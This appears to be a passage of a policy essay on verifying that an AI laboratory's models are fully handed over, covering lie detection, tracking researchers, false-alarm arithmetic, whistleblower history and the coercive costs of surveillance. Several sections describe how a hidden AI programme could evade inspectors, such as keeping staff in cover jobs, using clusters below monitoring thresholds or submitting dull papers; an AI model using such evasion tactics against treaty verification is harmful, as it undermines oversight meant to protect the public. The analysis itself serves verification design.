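With the strict setting, only one in 200 of the people who failed would be a spy. The lenient setting raises that to about one in 20, but most of the spies would pass and keep their jobs. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

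If an inspectorate verifying a handover initially puts the chance that a retained copy exists at 5%, and six of 300 staff would be involved if it did, the chance that any one employee is guilty is 0.1%, the same as in the Council's example. At the strict setting, the result is therefore also the same: 199 out of 200 employees who failed the test would be innocent.

Scher's argument still has some force if the only consequence of failing is a second interview. At the strict setting, about 48 people in an entirely honest laboratory would fail, which is a manageable number to interview again. But someone might treat the result as evidence, or leak it to a future employer. A handover also gives the most determined liars months to learn how to beat the test.

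#### AI-based methods

AI systems have done better than people at detecting lies in some experiments. Loconte and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models*, trained a language model on written statements that were known to be true or false. It classified about 80% of new statements correctly when they resembled the ones it was trained on, but its accuracy fell to around chance on a kind of statement it had not seen. An inspectorate would face this harder case, because it has no collection of AI engineers' proven lies about stolen models to train a detector on.

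*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested a general-purpose model without special training. In an interrogation setting, the model recognised about 86% of lies but only about 20% of true statements, because it judged most statements to be lies. Both studies used older models, and newer ones may well be more accurate.

These detectors would have to be extremely accurate to change the conclusion, though. Suppose a detector catches 80% of liars, and the inspectorate wants a flagged person to be as likely guilty as innocent. If each employee has a 0.1% chance of being guilty before the test, the detector can wrongly flag only about one honest employee in 1,250. None of these experiments came close to that error rate, and testing for one so low would take thousands of honest people in realistic conditions.

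Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detection would make interviews much stronger, but they recommend against developing it because governments could abuse it. AI seems more useful to an inspectorate for reading interview transcripts. It could notice that an engineer's account of a week in June doesn't match the storage logs or what three of her colleagues said, and a human inspector could then ask her why.

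## Tracking key researchers

Inspectors can only interview people they know about, and tracking helps them find the others. An inspectorate records where scarce experts work, what they publish and where they travel, then looks for unexplained changes. For example, a specialist might leave a university without a new employer, or a company that makes a weather app might hire 15 experts in training large models.

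### Rotblat's register and Bowen's regular questions

Rotblat wanted organisations of scientists to keep a register of people with the skills for a secret nuclear programme, and to note when they changed workplace or publishing habits, including when they stopped publishing. He also listed institutional warning signs, such as a university starting a project without a proper justification, recruiting more young scientists than the project's declared purpose required, or buying certain equipment in bulk. These signs could expose a programme that avoided well-known people, since it would still need to hire others.

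Rotblat had himself been a missing physicist in 1944, when he left the University of Liverpool for Los Alamos. Everyone there received their post at a single address, Box 1663 in Santa Fe, so a good register might have revealed the cluster.

He expected the register to operate in a world without secret research. The disarmament treaty would close or convert the weapons laboratories, scientists would publish freely, and colleagues would know roughly what everyone in their field was doing, so anybody who went quiet would stand out. AI companies already keep much of their research secret, which makes the method harder to apply to their researchers.

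Thirty years earlier, Russell Bowen of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little had suggested a more direct method. According to Portnoy, Bowen (1963) proposed in *Soviet Research and Development* that the international authority regularly question prominent scientists and engineers. Portnoy lists this as a way for informants to reach the authority, because a scientist with something to report would already have an appointment. The authority could also use the interviews to track researchers, since anyone who missed one would have to explain why.

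Bowen doubted that any amount of on-site inspection could cover every building where weapons research might take place. Catching a programme at the research stage would give other states more time to respond. Portnoy thought regular questioning probably intruded on national sovereignty more than governments would accept.

### What Flerov noticed in 1942

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov is the best-known example of someone detecting a secret programme from missing publications. In 1940 he helped discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously. He joined the air force after Germany invaded, but kept looking for new work on uranium. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing such articles, which had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that other countries had made the subject secret because they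 were trying to build an atomic bomb, and wrote to leading scientists and officials, including Stalin.

He was right about Britain and the United States. The conditions were unusually good because he knew the subject well, the field was small, and physicists normally published whatever they found.

The silence was much less informative about how far each country had got, because a large programme and a small one looked the same in the published literature. Linda Hall Library, an American science library, reports that Flerov found nothing on fission from Britain, the United States or Germany for two years. After the war he joined a Soviet mission to Germany, which discovered that the German project had not advanced very far, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

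The silence also began before the main American programme, the Manhattan Project, which started in 1942. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how a group of physicists tried in the spring of 1939 to persuade others to hold back their findings on chain reactions, because they foresaw how powerful nuclear weapons would be. Missing papers can therefore mean that researchers think a subject is dangerous, whether or not anyone is building anything. AI researchers might stop publishing for the same reason.

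It is unclear whether Stalin saw Flerov's letter. A 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, in The New York Review of Books, suggests that spies may have mattered more. Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, although Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the British had planted the information. Flerov's evidence could have eased that doubt, because one person could forge a report, but faking the silence would have required physicists in several countries to stop publishing.

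### Why people may be easier to watch than chips

Scher's figure of eight H100 chips, enough for about half of the innovations studied, comes from Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. He estimated the hardware and total computation used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, came from experiments on a single machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

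*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put clusters of more than 16 H100s under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to the draft agreement, clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Even if inspectors found every cluster above the limit, a hidden team could legally own enough chips to develop half of Barnett's innovations. Researchers who could use those chips well are scarcer than the chips, and their former colleagues may notice when they disappear.

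Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and unpublished work by closed companies such as OpenAI. Researchers therefore used more computing power than he counted, although he notes that they could have managed with less if necessary. The amount of hardware behind innovations has more than doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, and the draft agreement says inspectors may not be able to find a cluster of that size. Tracking researchers may lose some of its advantage as research needs more chips, and it will lose more if AI does the research.

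People can also work for a hidden programme without moving. An engineer might keep her declared job and do the hidden work in the evenings. One case in the draft agreement is a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The register would show the same employer and address as before.

### How many people to watch

Scher's central figure of tens of thousands lies between a count of technical staff at frontier companies (thousands) and one of all software engineers and AI chip company employees (tens of millions). He takes these numbers from the draft agreement, which he co-wrote, so the two don't confirm each other. The draft gives sizes for several groups:

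| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of one Amazon laboratory would trust with the computing budget for a frontier model | under 150 |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is partly guesswork. Contributor lists for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, add up to 2,708 people. The rest is the draft's allowance for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little for their researchers to be counted. If 5,000 is right, the lists leave out nearly half of the people an inspectorate would most want to watch.

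An inspectorate could follow 150 people individually, but the organisers of a hidden programme would guess who was being followed and might recruit the next 150 instead. A list of 70,000 would be harder to avoid, but the organisers would have no interest in most of the people on it.

### What the draft agreement would require

Article IX of the draft agreement requires each state to have an agency that knows the domestic researchers working close to the banned subjects and keeps in touch with them. At the international level, a research division would develop ways of checking compliance, and the article suggests three:

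- American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to work on banned subjects or now work in neighbouring fields.
- The division monitors the employment status of the same people.
- American and Chinese auditors work full time inside selected organisations, including former AI research organisations.

The division would compile the results into reports for the Executive Council, leaving out as much private information as it could. The article doesn't say how often the division would check someone's job, or what would count as suspicious.

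A laboratory that has handed over its models would probably count as a former AI research organisation, so the third measure fits a handover well. The second measure would need an earlier starting point, because inspectors also have to know who worked on the old models and had access to them.

If the state is the outgoing holder, its own agency would be reporting where its researchers are. That agency could give 20 people plausible posts in a transport ministry. An inspectorate would have to compare the official record with sources the state doesn't control, such as conference programmes and co-authors abroad.

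According to the draft, a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips. It would be less likely to notice a few researchers using ordinary hardware to develop a different kind of AI, because they might look like any other small research group.

### A false-alarm calculation

Suppose an inspectorate tracks 20,000 researchers and flags everyone who changes jobs or stops publishing. In one year, 3,000 innocent people do so, and so do all 20 members of a hidden team. The share of flags that are right is

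20 / (3,000 + 20) ≈ 0.7%

A flag still raises the chance that a researcher belongs to the team from 0.1% to 0.7%, but more than 99 in every 100 flagged people have done nothing wrong. If half of the team kept their old jobs as cover, only 0.3% of flagged people would belong to the team.

The calculation also assumes that a hidden team exists. If the inspectorate puts the chance of that at 5%, it should expect only about one flag in 3,000 to be right.

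Interviewing everyone flagged would be feasible. With two inspectors at each 90-minute interview, 3,020 interviews would take about 9,000 hours of inspectors' time, or four and a half working years for one person. But inspectors who have cleared 150 people in a row may not question the next one very carefully.

### Signals that narrow the list

Other evidence could remove most innocent people from the list before anyone interviews them. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring and chip rentals, and communications intelligence to watch high-risk organisations and people. He also mentions methods that companies use to catch staff who secretly hold a second job, such as monitoring network activity and when people enter a building. These might catch an engineer who works for a hidden programme in the evenings.

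The table uses invented rates to show how three checks might work in sequence. Each check clears 90% of the remaining innocent people, but also wrongly clears some of the team.

| Who remains on the list | Innocent people | Team members | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who changed jobs or stopped publishing | 3,000 | 20 | 0.7% |
| Those whose new employer can't be confirmed | 300 | 16 | 5% |
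| Those with a former close colleague also on the list | 30 | 12 | 29% |
| Those whose group has bought or rented AI chips | 3 | 8 | 73% |

The checks miss 12 of the 20 team members, but this may not matter much because finding one of them could lead inspectors to the rest.

The final figure is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that innocent people who stay on the list after one check are no more likely than anyone else to stay on it after the next. For example, several innocent researchers might leave a laboratory together to found a start-up, rent thousands of chips and refuse to say what they are working on. They would stay on the list after every check. A worldwide research ban might make such companies rare, but a handover by one laboratory would leave its competitors free to found and fund them.

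### When silence is normal

Flerov could learn something from physicists' silence because they had been publishing until then. Many AI researchers work for companies that release little about their methods, so a researcher who stops publishing, or who has published nothing for three years, may simply work for one of them.

A handover could make it even harder to find a hidden programme by looking for researchers who stop publishing. The custodian would probably keep its research secret, so hundreds of people might stop publishing in the month they joined it. If a hidden programme recruited 20 researchers that month, they would be hard to pick out.

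The inspectorate could replace the public record with a private one. Scher describes rules under which high-risk organisations and researchers would register their research plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. He intends the rules to prevent banned research, but they would also show who was producing work and who had stopped. Someone who spent two years on an approved project without submitting anything would stand out, even if none of the project's results were public. The rules would have to cover both the custodian and the outgoing holder, and either could evade them by submitting dull papers under the names of people who were working on something else.

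### The science centres of the 1990s

After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists were badly paid, and Western governments worried that other states would recruit them. The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994 to pay them for peaceful research, and a similar centre opened in Kyiv soon afterwards. The draft agreement cites the Moscow centre as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment.

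Scientists had a reason to come forward because the centres offered them grants and contact with foreign colleagues. The centres then had the names of the people on each project, records of their work and a right to visit. A secret police file might have contained the same information, but the scientists would have had no reason to help keep it accurate.

The centres were much less effective at keeping track of everyone. In 2001 the US General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, found that the State Department lacked complete information on the number and location of senior weapons scientists. Russia had also not given the department access to scientists at many institutes under the Ministry of Defence. Many scientists worked on the centres' projects only part time, and the department did not monitor the rest of their work.

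In 2007, auditors examined projects in a related US Department of Energy programme that had paid about 6,450 people, and found that more than half of them had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. A programme that pays people to register will attract some who don't need watching, while the scientists in closed military institutes may never apply.

The payments may have reduced the danger in a different way. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. But the survey recorded only what scientists said about working abroad. It did not show whether grants made them less willing to join a hidden programme run by their own government, and the centres had no obvious way of detecting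 one.

AI researchers would also cost more to employ. The centres could attract physicists with modest grants because their institutes often paid them late, whereas a leading AI researcher can choose between several rich companies. Employing 300 people at an average of $1 million a year would cost $300 million, which is still small next to the cost of a frontier data centre.

### Staff after a handover

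Tracking works better on the staff of one laboratory than on a whole profession. Suppose a laboratory with 300 technical staff hands over its models. A year later, 200 work for the custodian, 60 work elsewhere, and 25 are still with the laboratory on products unrelated to frontier AI. The inspectorate can't account for the other 15, so it flags them. If ten of them have ordinary reasons, such as illness or a dislike of being contacted, and five have joined a hidden programme, a third of the flags are correct.

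**Those who join the custodian** are easy to track, because it pays them and knows when they come to work, but they could still have kept something. In case A, all six people with a copy of the model might join the custodian and leave the drive at home, and their employment records would show nothing unusual. Tracking might help only if they later resigned within a few weeks of each other.

**Researchers who leave for other work** could receive an offer modelled on those of the science centres. The custodian might pay them for two years to do safety research or teach, if they reported any change of job and met an inspector twice a year. The payments should cover most of their working time, because part-time grants would leave the same gap the American auditors found. People who decline the offer shouldn't automatically become suspects, since many will have found better-paid work. Their new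 employers can confirm where they are.

People who can't be accounted for should be few enough for inspectors to look into each case. Inspectors would first ask each missing person's former colleagues and family whether the person is well. They could then check whether several of the missing people had worked on the same model or left in the same month. A single missing accountant would mean little, but five missing people from the team that trained the largest model would justify a search for their new workplace.

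Inspectors also need to track the 25 who stayed with the laboratory. In case B, a hidden programme has 150 people, and it could not take them all from the old technical staff without causing obvious absences. The organisers would probably keep some under ordinary job titles and recruit the rest from outside. Rotblat's institutional signs would then be more useful than the register. If the laboratory says it now makes only a speech product with 25 engineers, inspectors could ask why it hired another 80 in a year.

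To make these comparisons, the inspectorate needs a complete staff list from before the handover, including contractors and people who left in the previous two years. A government taking over from a private laboratory can check the list against tax records. If a government is handing over the AI, it controls those records, so foreign inspectors would have to build much of the list themselves.

The list also goes out of date. Within a few years, a hidden programme could recruit graduates who had never worked for the laboratory and were not on the list. To keep it current, the inspectorate would have to add each year's new specialists, most of whom would have had nothing to do with the handover.

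## What these methods cost the people they rely on

A list of a laboratory's former staff helps inspectors find a hidden programme, but it also burdens the people on it. They have to explain their career changes to officials, and a foreign power that obtained the list could use it to recruit or harm them. Coercive cost is the pressure, surveillance, punishment or danger that a verification method brings on people. There are four kinds:

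1. Punishment of people who report a violation.
2. Compulsion to report one, or to answer questions about it.
3. Surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong.
4. Danger from others learning who someone is and what they know.

When the people these methods rely on are punished, the government under inspection is usually responsible. The inspectorate itself can subject them to compulsion and surveillance, and they may be in danger from a rival state that the inspectorate does not control.

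### Punishment for reporting

In March 1929 the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article by Walter Kreiser, an aviation expert, about secret government support for military flying, which the Treaty of Versailles banned. In 1931 Germany's highest court sentenced Kreiser and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served about seven months before an amnesty freed him. The Nazis arrested him in February 1933 and sent him to concentration camps, where he became seriously ill. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938, still under police guard. Only the 1931 sentence was punishment for the article, since the Nazis had many reasons to hate Ossietzky.

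The court defended the sentence by arguing that a secret remains a secret even if the operation behind it is illegal. It said a citizen who wanted the law enforced could complain to the German authorities but must not tell foreigners. Those authorities, however, were running the operation. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice still refused to reopen the case.

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave photographs and a description of its weapons work to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him before the story appeared. A court tried him behind closed doors and sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission and renewed these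 restrictions year after year.

Israel could argue that he had promised to keep the secrets and that his details might help an enemy. Israel had also never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he exposed no breach of it, and a whistleblower clause in that treaty would not have covered him. But these points hardly explain the solitary confinement, or the restrictions imposed almost 20 years after he last saw the plant.

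Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at a Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons, fared better. In September 1992 he and a colleague wrote in *Moscow News* that Russia had created a new kind of nerve agent while negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The security service arrested him the following month. Prosecutors relied partly on unpublished rules about what was secret, and dropped the case in 1994. The agents became known as Novichok. In 2019, after one was used in an attack in England, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added them to its list of controlled chemicals.

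Mirzayanov spoke before the convention opened for signature, so it could not have protected him. A laboratory or state planning to withhold something would also probably start before a handover treaty took effect. Protection should therefore cover reports made during the negotiations.

### A right to report or a duty

Rotblat wanted reporting to be both a right and a duty. Someone who would rather not get involved could stay silent if reporting were only a right, but a duty backed by Bohn's criminal penalty would make her silence an offence.

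If an engineer has a duty to report, she can tell colleagues who call her a traitor that she had no choice. But the duty also punishes people who stay silent out of fear. An engineer who says nothing for her first month has already committed a crime, which gives her a new reason to say nothing in the second. A treaty that imposed a duty to report would need an amnesty for late reports.

The duty also conflicts with the secrecy laws that most countries would keep. In 1958 the legal scholar Louis Henkin examined whether American law would allow arms inspection. *International Inspection* (1959), an article in the journal *International Organization*, reports that he found no major constitutional barriers. He was more struck that inspection could mean virtually abolishing security classification and prosecutions for espionage, and he thought discussions that assumed this had "an air of unreality".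 The article adds that Melman's proposed rewards conflict with national definitions of loyalty and treason.

Espionage laws would almost certainly remain in force during an AI handover. An engineer who sees an unfamiliar cluster may not know whether it breaks the treaty. If she has only a right to report it, she can lawfully stay silent while she finds out. If she has a duty to report it, she risks prosecution either for reporting a cluster that turns out to be allowed or for staying silent about one that isn't.

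Ordinary criminal law tends to limit duties to report crimes. Germany punishes people who fail to report certain grave crimes they know are planned, such as murder. American federal law makes it an offence to conceal a serious crime, but the courts generally require some act of concealment beyond silence. The US Constitution also protects people from having to incriminate themselves, so the government could compel the six people in case A to talk about the model they copied only if it gave them immunity.

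#### Informing in East Germany

East Germany is the usual warning about a society in which people report on each other. In 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had roughly 180,000 unofficial informers in a population of about 16 million, or about one for every 90 people. The Stasi instructed its officers to recruit informers through political conviction, personal advantage or compromising material, so some informers believed in the work and others had little choice. The law also punished people who failed to report certain crimes against the state.

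When the Stasi files opened in 1992, the dissident Vera Wollenberger learned that her husband had informed on her. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders, where the density of informers differed. Counties with more informers had lower trust and lower incomes after reunification.

The Stasi wanted to know about opinions, friendships and plans to leave the country, and it used what it learned to ruin people's lives. A treaty limited to hidden AI would require people to report much less, so the study's results don't transfer directly. But if all 300 technical staff of a laboratory had to report or face prison, each would work among 299 potential informers. They might stop discussing their work with one another, so fewer of them would know anything worth reporting.

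A narrower duty can be useful. Scher cites a 1973 order in which the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Their replies filled almost 700 pages and later exposed domestic spying and assassination plots. Schlesinger wanted the answers, which made it much safer to give them. A custodian that wants the truth could likewise order the staff it takes on to list the copies they know about. Everyone else should probably have a right to report but no duty to do so.

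### Surveillance of people who have done nothing

The false-alarm calculation shows that most of the people an inspectorate tracks will be innocent. Some governments already restrict AI researchers for reasons of their own. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that people doing advanced AI work in China, including those at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad (cited in Fortune, 2026). China had long held the passports of academics and executives at state-owned firms, but extending travel controls to private AI companies was new.

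By September the rules also required the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get approval for even short trips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). It isn't clear how many families this affects.

A separate decree that took effect on 15 September lets officials bar citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (Zhou 2026, *China's new exit and entry regulation*). These bans have no fixed time limit. The authorities must normally notify the person in writing, but may withhold the notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

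In March 2026, before the decree, the authorities summoned the two co-founders of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, to Beijing and barred them from leaving during a review of the company's sale to Meta, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. China's Commerce Ministry said it was unaware of the matter, but the foundation's *Expanding Tools Control Foreign-Related Economic Activity* notes that the ministry did not deny the bans.

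Restrictions on employment are also growing. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes Chinese investment rules, in force since July 2026, that limit sending technical staff to work abroad. The United States has narrower controls. Since 2022 it has required Americans to get a licence before supporting certain advanced chip production in China, and people with American security clearances must report foreign travel.

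China's State Council defends the September decree as a way to protect sovereignty, security and development. Every government has some interest in stopping technology theft. But the political scientist Chong Ja Ian objects in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define security vaguely and change the definition easily.

Human rights law sets three main tests for a limit on leaving a country: it must have a clear legal basis, be necessary for a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. Human Rights Watch (2025) adds that the limit must not discriminate and must be the least restrictive measure that would work. A government also has to explain how a particular person's departure would threaten national security. The table applies the three main tests to China's rules and to an inspectorate's register of a laboratory's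 former staff.

| Test | China's restrictions | A register after a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | The decree is public but leaves key terms undefined, and the rules for AI staff are known mainly from press reports | The treaty can publish who goes on the register and what it records |
| Necessity | Protecting technology is a legitimate aim, but a possible danger is enough for a ban | Easy to show for people who handled the models, and hard to show for a whole profession |
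| Proportionality | Some bans have no fixed end, and some restrictions cover relatives | Two meetings a year for two years seem reasonable, but a travel ban would not |

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) concludes that the decree violates the right to leave one's country. In 1998 China signed the main UN treaty containing that right, but it has never ratified it, so an inspectorate couldn't rely on the treaty to protect Chinese engineers.

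These restrictions would also weaken other parts of a handover agreement. An engineer who needs permission to travel can't easily attend an interview abroad, and if her children need it too, the state can keep them at home while she goes, which makes the offer of asylum worth very little to her. The Business Times article suggests that ambitious engineers may decide to leave earlier in their careers. An inspectorate that tracked people too closely could also drive engineers to countries outside the agreement.

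### Danger from being named

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists reportedly linked to the country's nuclear programme and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's nuclear weapons work, died in an ambush in November 2020. Israel never formally claimed these attacks, though most outside accounts attribute them to Israel. In June 2025, Israel openly killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, including Abbasi.

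The UN Security Council had published two of these names in Resolution 1747 of March 2007, which put Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh under sanctions and noted that Iran had refused the IAEA's request to interview Fakhrizadeh. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, also named Fakhrizadeh on television in 2018.

Nobody has shown publicly that the killers used the UN list. The four who died between 2010 and 2012 were not on it, so the killers must have had other sources. In January 2012 Iranian officials said they suspected the killers had used the sanctions lists and IAEA interviews with scientists, but they published no proof. An intelligence service able to carry out such attacks could probably have identified the leading scientists without help.

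The argument for keeping names is that inspectors can't interview people they can't identify. Many AI researchers also publish under their own names, so a list of names alone would add little to what a rival already knows. But a register might reveal much more, including where someone works now, where they live, and that inspectors consider them important.

Even the suspicion of a leak gives governments a respectable reason to refuse interviews. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 attacks. The killings of Iranian nuclear scientists also removed witnesses, including Fakhrizadeh, whom the agency had wanted to question.

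An inspectorate could show each inspector only the records of the people he is due to interview, keep addresses separate from job histories, and record every search of the register. These precautions would achieve little if the treaty also included the draft agreement's rule that the US and Chinese governments receive everything unfiltered.

### Whom an insider should be loyal to

Rotblat's case for reporting on one's own government rests on four premises:

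1. People owe loyalty to the groups that keep them secure.
2. When loyalties conflict, the larger group comes first because it can provide greater security.
3. Nuclear weapons threaten everyone, so humanity is now such a group.
4. Reporting a secret weapon protects humanity.

He observed that groups of all kinds, from school classes to trade unions, have a code against telling on each other, and that bullies exploit it. That is a good reason not to treat loyalty as absolute. The second premise is weaker, because a larger group doesn't always protect people better. A state gives its citizens police and courts, while the United Nations can't protect an engineer from her own government. It seems more plausible that humanity's claim comes first only where no state can deal with the threat alone.

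The fourth premise applies poorly to an AI handover. If every state gives up its nuclear weapons, nobody has an arsenal, but after an AI handover the custodian still has the models. An engineer who trusts her old laboratory more than the custodian might sincerely believe that keeping a copy protects humanity. Rotblat's argument would then imply that she should stay silent, so whoever designs the handover also has to persuade the staff that the custodian should be trusted with the models.

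The opposing argument is that a state may not ask its citizens to serve a foreign inspectorate. It also has premises one can examine separately:

1. A state needs some secrets to protect its people.
2. Individual citizens can't reliably judge which ones.
3. A foreign inspectorate doesn't answer to those citizens and may be helping a rival.

Portnoy took the second premise seriously, and mentioned the criticism that no major power would let its citizens decide for themselves when disloyalty is required. He replied mainly to the first, arguing that satellites and missile submarines had made much military secrecy pointless, and that deterrence even required each side to know something about the other's forces. His reply is less convincing for AI, because a rival that learns how a model works may be able to build it. But a report of a hidden programme need not explain how its models work.

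The third premise depends on who runs the inspectorate and how much its staff pass on. It also assumes that citizens have someone at home who will listen, and Ossietzky had no one. Some scientists in the 1950s evidently saw no conflict in working for an inspectorate. *International Inspection* cites a poll from Melman's book in which 68 per cent of the Columbia University scientists, engineers and political scientists surveyed said they would serve a two-year term in one.

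#### Whether a lawful report can still be disloyal

Rotblat thought that making reporting lawful would remove its stigma, since the law would only support a promise the government had already made on its citizens' behalf. This answers much of the opposing argument, because the engineer's legislature has already decided which secrets she may give up. Officials who run a hidden programme are then the ones defying the state's decision.

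The German parliament had approved the Treaty of Versailles and made it law, but the courts still treated Ossietzky's disclosure as a crime. Many Germans thought the treaty illegitimate because the Allies had forced their country to sign it. A handover treaty would need both an explicit exception to the secrecy laws and public consent that judges and neighbours recognised.

Repealing a law also leaves informal punishment in place. Portnoy pointed out that the Soviet Communist Party's own discipline stood above state law. An AI company has nothing like that power, but in a small field, an engineer's former colleagues can still refuse to work with her. Her friends may not forgive her either, even if she can cite a treaty to answer the accusation of treason.

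### Lie detectors and stings

Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors, and they left other easily abused technologies off their list of selected research problems. Scher would sponsor research into lie detection, but he ranks it second to last in priority among methods for finding covert projects, ahead of only sting operations.

A good lie detector might clear 294 honest people in an afternoon and spare them months of suspicion. Present methods can't do this, and one that could would also be useful to every employer and police force. A government could use it to check whom its engineers vote for, or whether they have ever contacted the inspectorate. The second question alone could destroy a whistleblower programme, because it would expose the people who had been promised anonymity.

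Governments already use weaker tools this way. In 1988 the United States barred most private employers from giving staff polygraph tests, but exempted government agencies. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security gave employees polygraph tests to find out who had been leaking to journalists. If an inspectorate made lie detection a normal part of treaty compliance, such uses would be harder to object to.

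Sting operations raise a different problem. Scher suggests that agents could pose as recruiters for a hidden programme to catch researchers willing to join it or chip owners willing to rent it their chips. Police use similar methods against drug dealers and terrorists. The advantage is that genuine organisers would find it harder to recruit if everyone they approached suspected a trap.

But a sting can create the crime it detects. In 2009 the FBI arrested four men from Newburgh, New York, over a plot to bomb synagogues. An FBI informant had devised much of the plan and offered one of them $250,000. In 2023 the federal judge who had sentenced them ordered the early release of three and called the government the real lead conspirator. A researcher who has just lost her job may likewise accept a multimillion-dollar offer that she would never have sought.

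Stings also damage the inspectorate's relations with honest staff. An engineer who knows that inspectors sometimes pose as recruiters has good reason to distrust recruiters, and also to distrust inspectors, who may be government agents looking for informants. An inspectorate could limit the harm by using stings only against people already implicated by other evidence. In case A, for example, an agent might pose as a buyer after inspectors hear that someone is offering the model for sale.

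### What safeguards can do

Narrow questions protect private lives as well as trade secrets. An engineer who has to account for a whole week may reveal an affair, an illness or a political meeting. Inspectors should be able to ask which machines she used without learning where she spent her evenings. The treaty should also ban governments from using her answers in tax cases, immigration cases or unrelated prosecutions. That ban would be much easier to enforce if governments never received the answers.

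A time limit on restrictions is useful only if they actually end. Vanunu's restrictions came up for renewal every year, and the authorities renewed them each time. The treaty could require new evidence about that person before each renewal. The right period for a retained copy isn't obvious, because the copy becomes less valuable if other developers keep improving their models but could stay dangerous for decades if the handover is part of a general halt.

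It is hard for people to consent freely to tracking when refusing means losing their jobs. The custodian could require tracking only for people who will have access to its models, and keep it voluntary for everyone else. Asking for consent makes surveillance fairer, but not much better at finding the six thieves, who could also refuse, or sign and lie.

Compensation makes the inspectorate bear some of the burden it imposes. If the custodian paid 300 former staff $50,000 each a year for two years in return for travel notices and interviews, it would cost $30 million. Having to pay might discourage the inspectorate from tracking 20,000 people simply because it can. Anyone whom inspectors wrongly suspect should receive more money and a written statement that they have been cleared. Money helps much less when someone's family is in danger.

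A lawyer can tell an engineer which secrets the treaty allows her to discuss and whether confessing will give her immunity. She should get this advice before the interview, from someone neither her employer nor her government pays. But if the six interviewees shared a lawyer, he could help them match their stories, perhaps without realising it. Each should have a separate lawyer, and a fund could pay the fees.

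Independent review is probably the most important safeguard, because somebody has to enforce the other safeguards. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country could approve searches of homes, files and computers. The judge would need to see the evidence and be able to refuse. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve enforcement actions when a tool both monitors and enforces. The same rule could apply before anyone restricts a person's travel. Review is weakest where a state controls its own judges, because that state would also try to influence the choice of an international judge.

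### Why the smallest violation invites the harshest methods

In case B, 150 people run a hidden programme, and inspectors can look for it mostly through organisations, by examining warehouses, payrolls, power bills and chip purchases. People still have to answer questions, but mainly about their work, and a company has a much weaker claim to privacy than a family does.

The drive in case A could be in a kitchen cupboard. Inspectors who want to find it will be tempted to search homes, read private messages and question spouses. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a laboratory has six thieves among its 300 technical staff. Over 20 handovers, inspectors would search 6,000 homes and could expect six to belong to thieves. Even those six searches might fail, because the thieves could have left the drive with a friend or buried it in a garden.

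A serious danger justifies a restriction only if the restriction is likely to reduce it. A stolen model might cause a catastrophe, but searching thousands of homes for an object the size of a phone would do little against careful thieves and would intrude on almost everyone else. If the danger alone made almost any search proportionate, a failed search could always justify a harsher one.

Less intrusive methods should come first. The custodian can restrict access to the weights before the handover, offer immunity to the first participant who confesses, and keep inviting people to talk. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people, so it makes sense to look for signs that someone is running a retained copy, where possible. A copy running on a few chips may still escape notice. Before the handover, states should decide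 how much of that risk to accept, because a government that believes a model is missing is unlikely to set careful limits on its own search.
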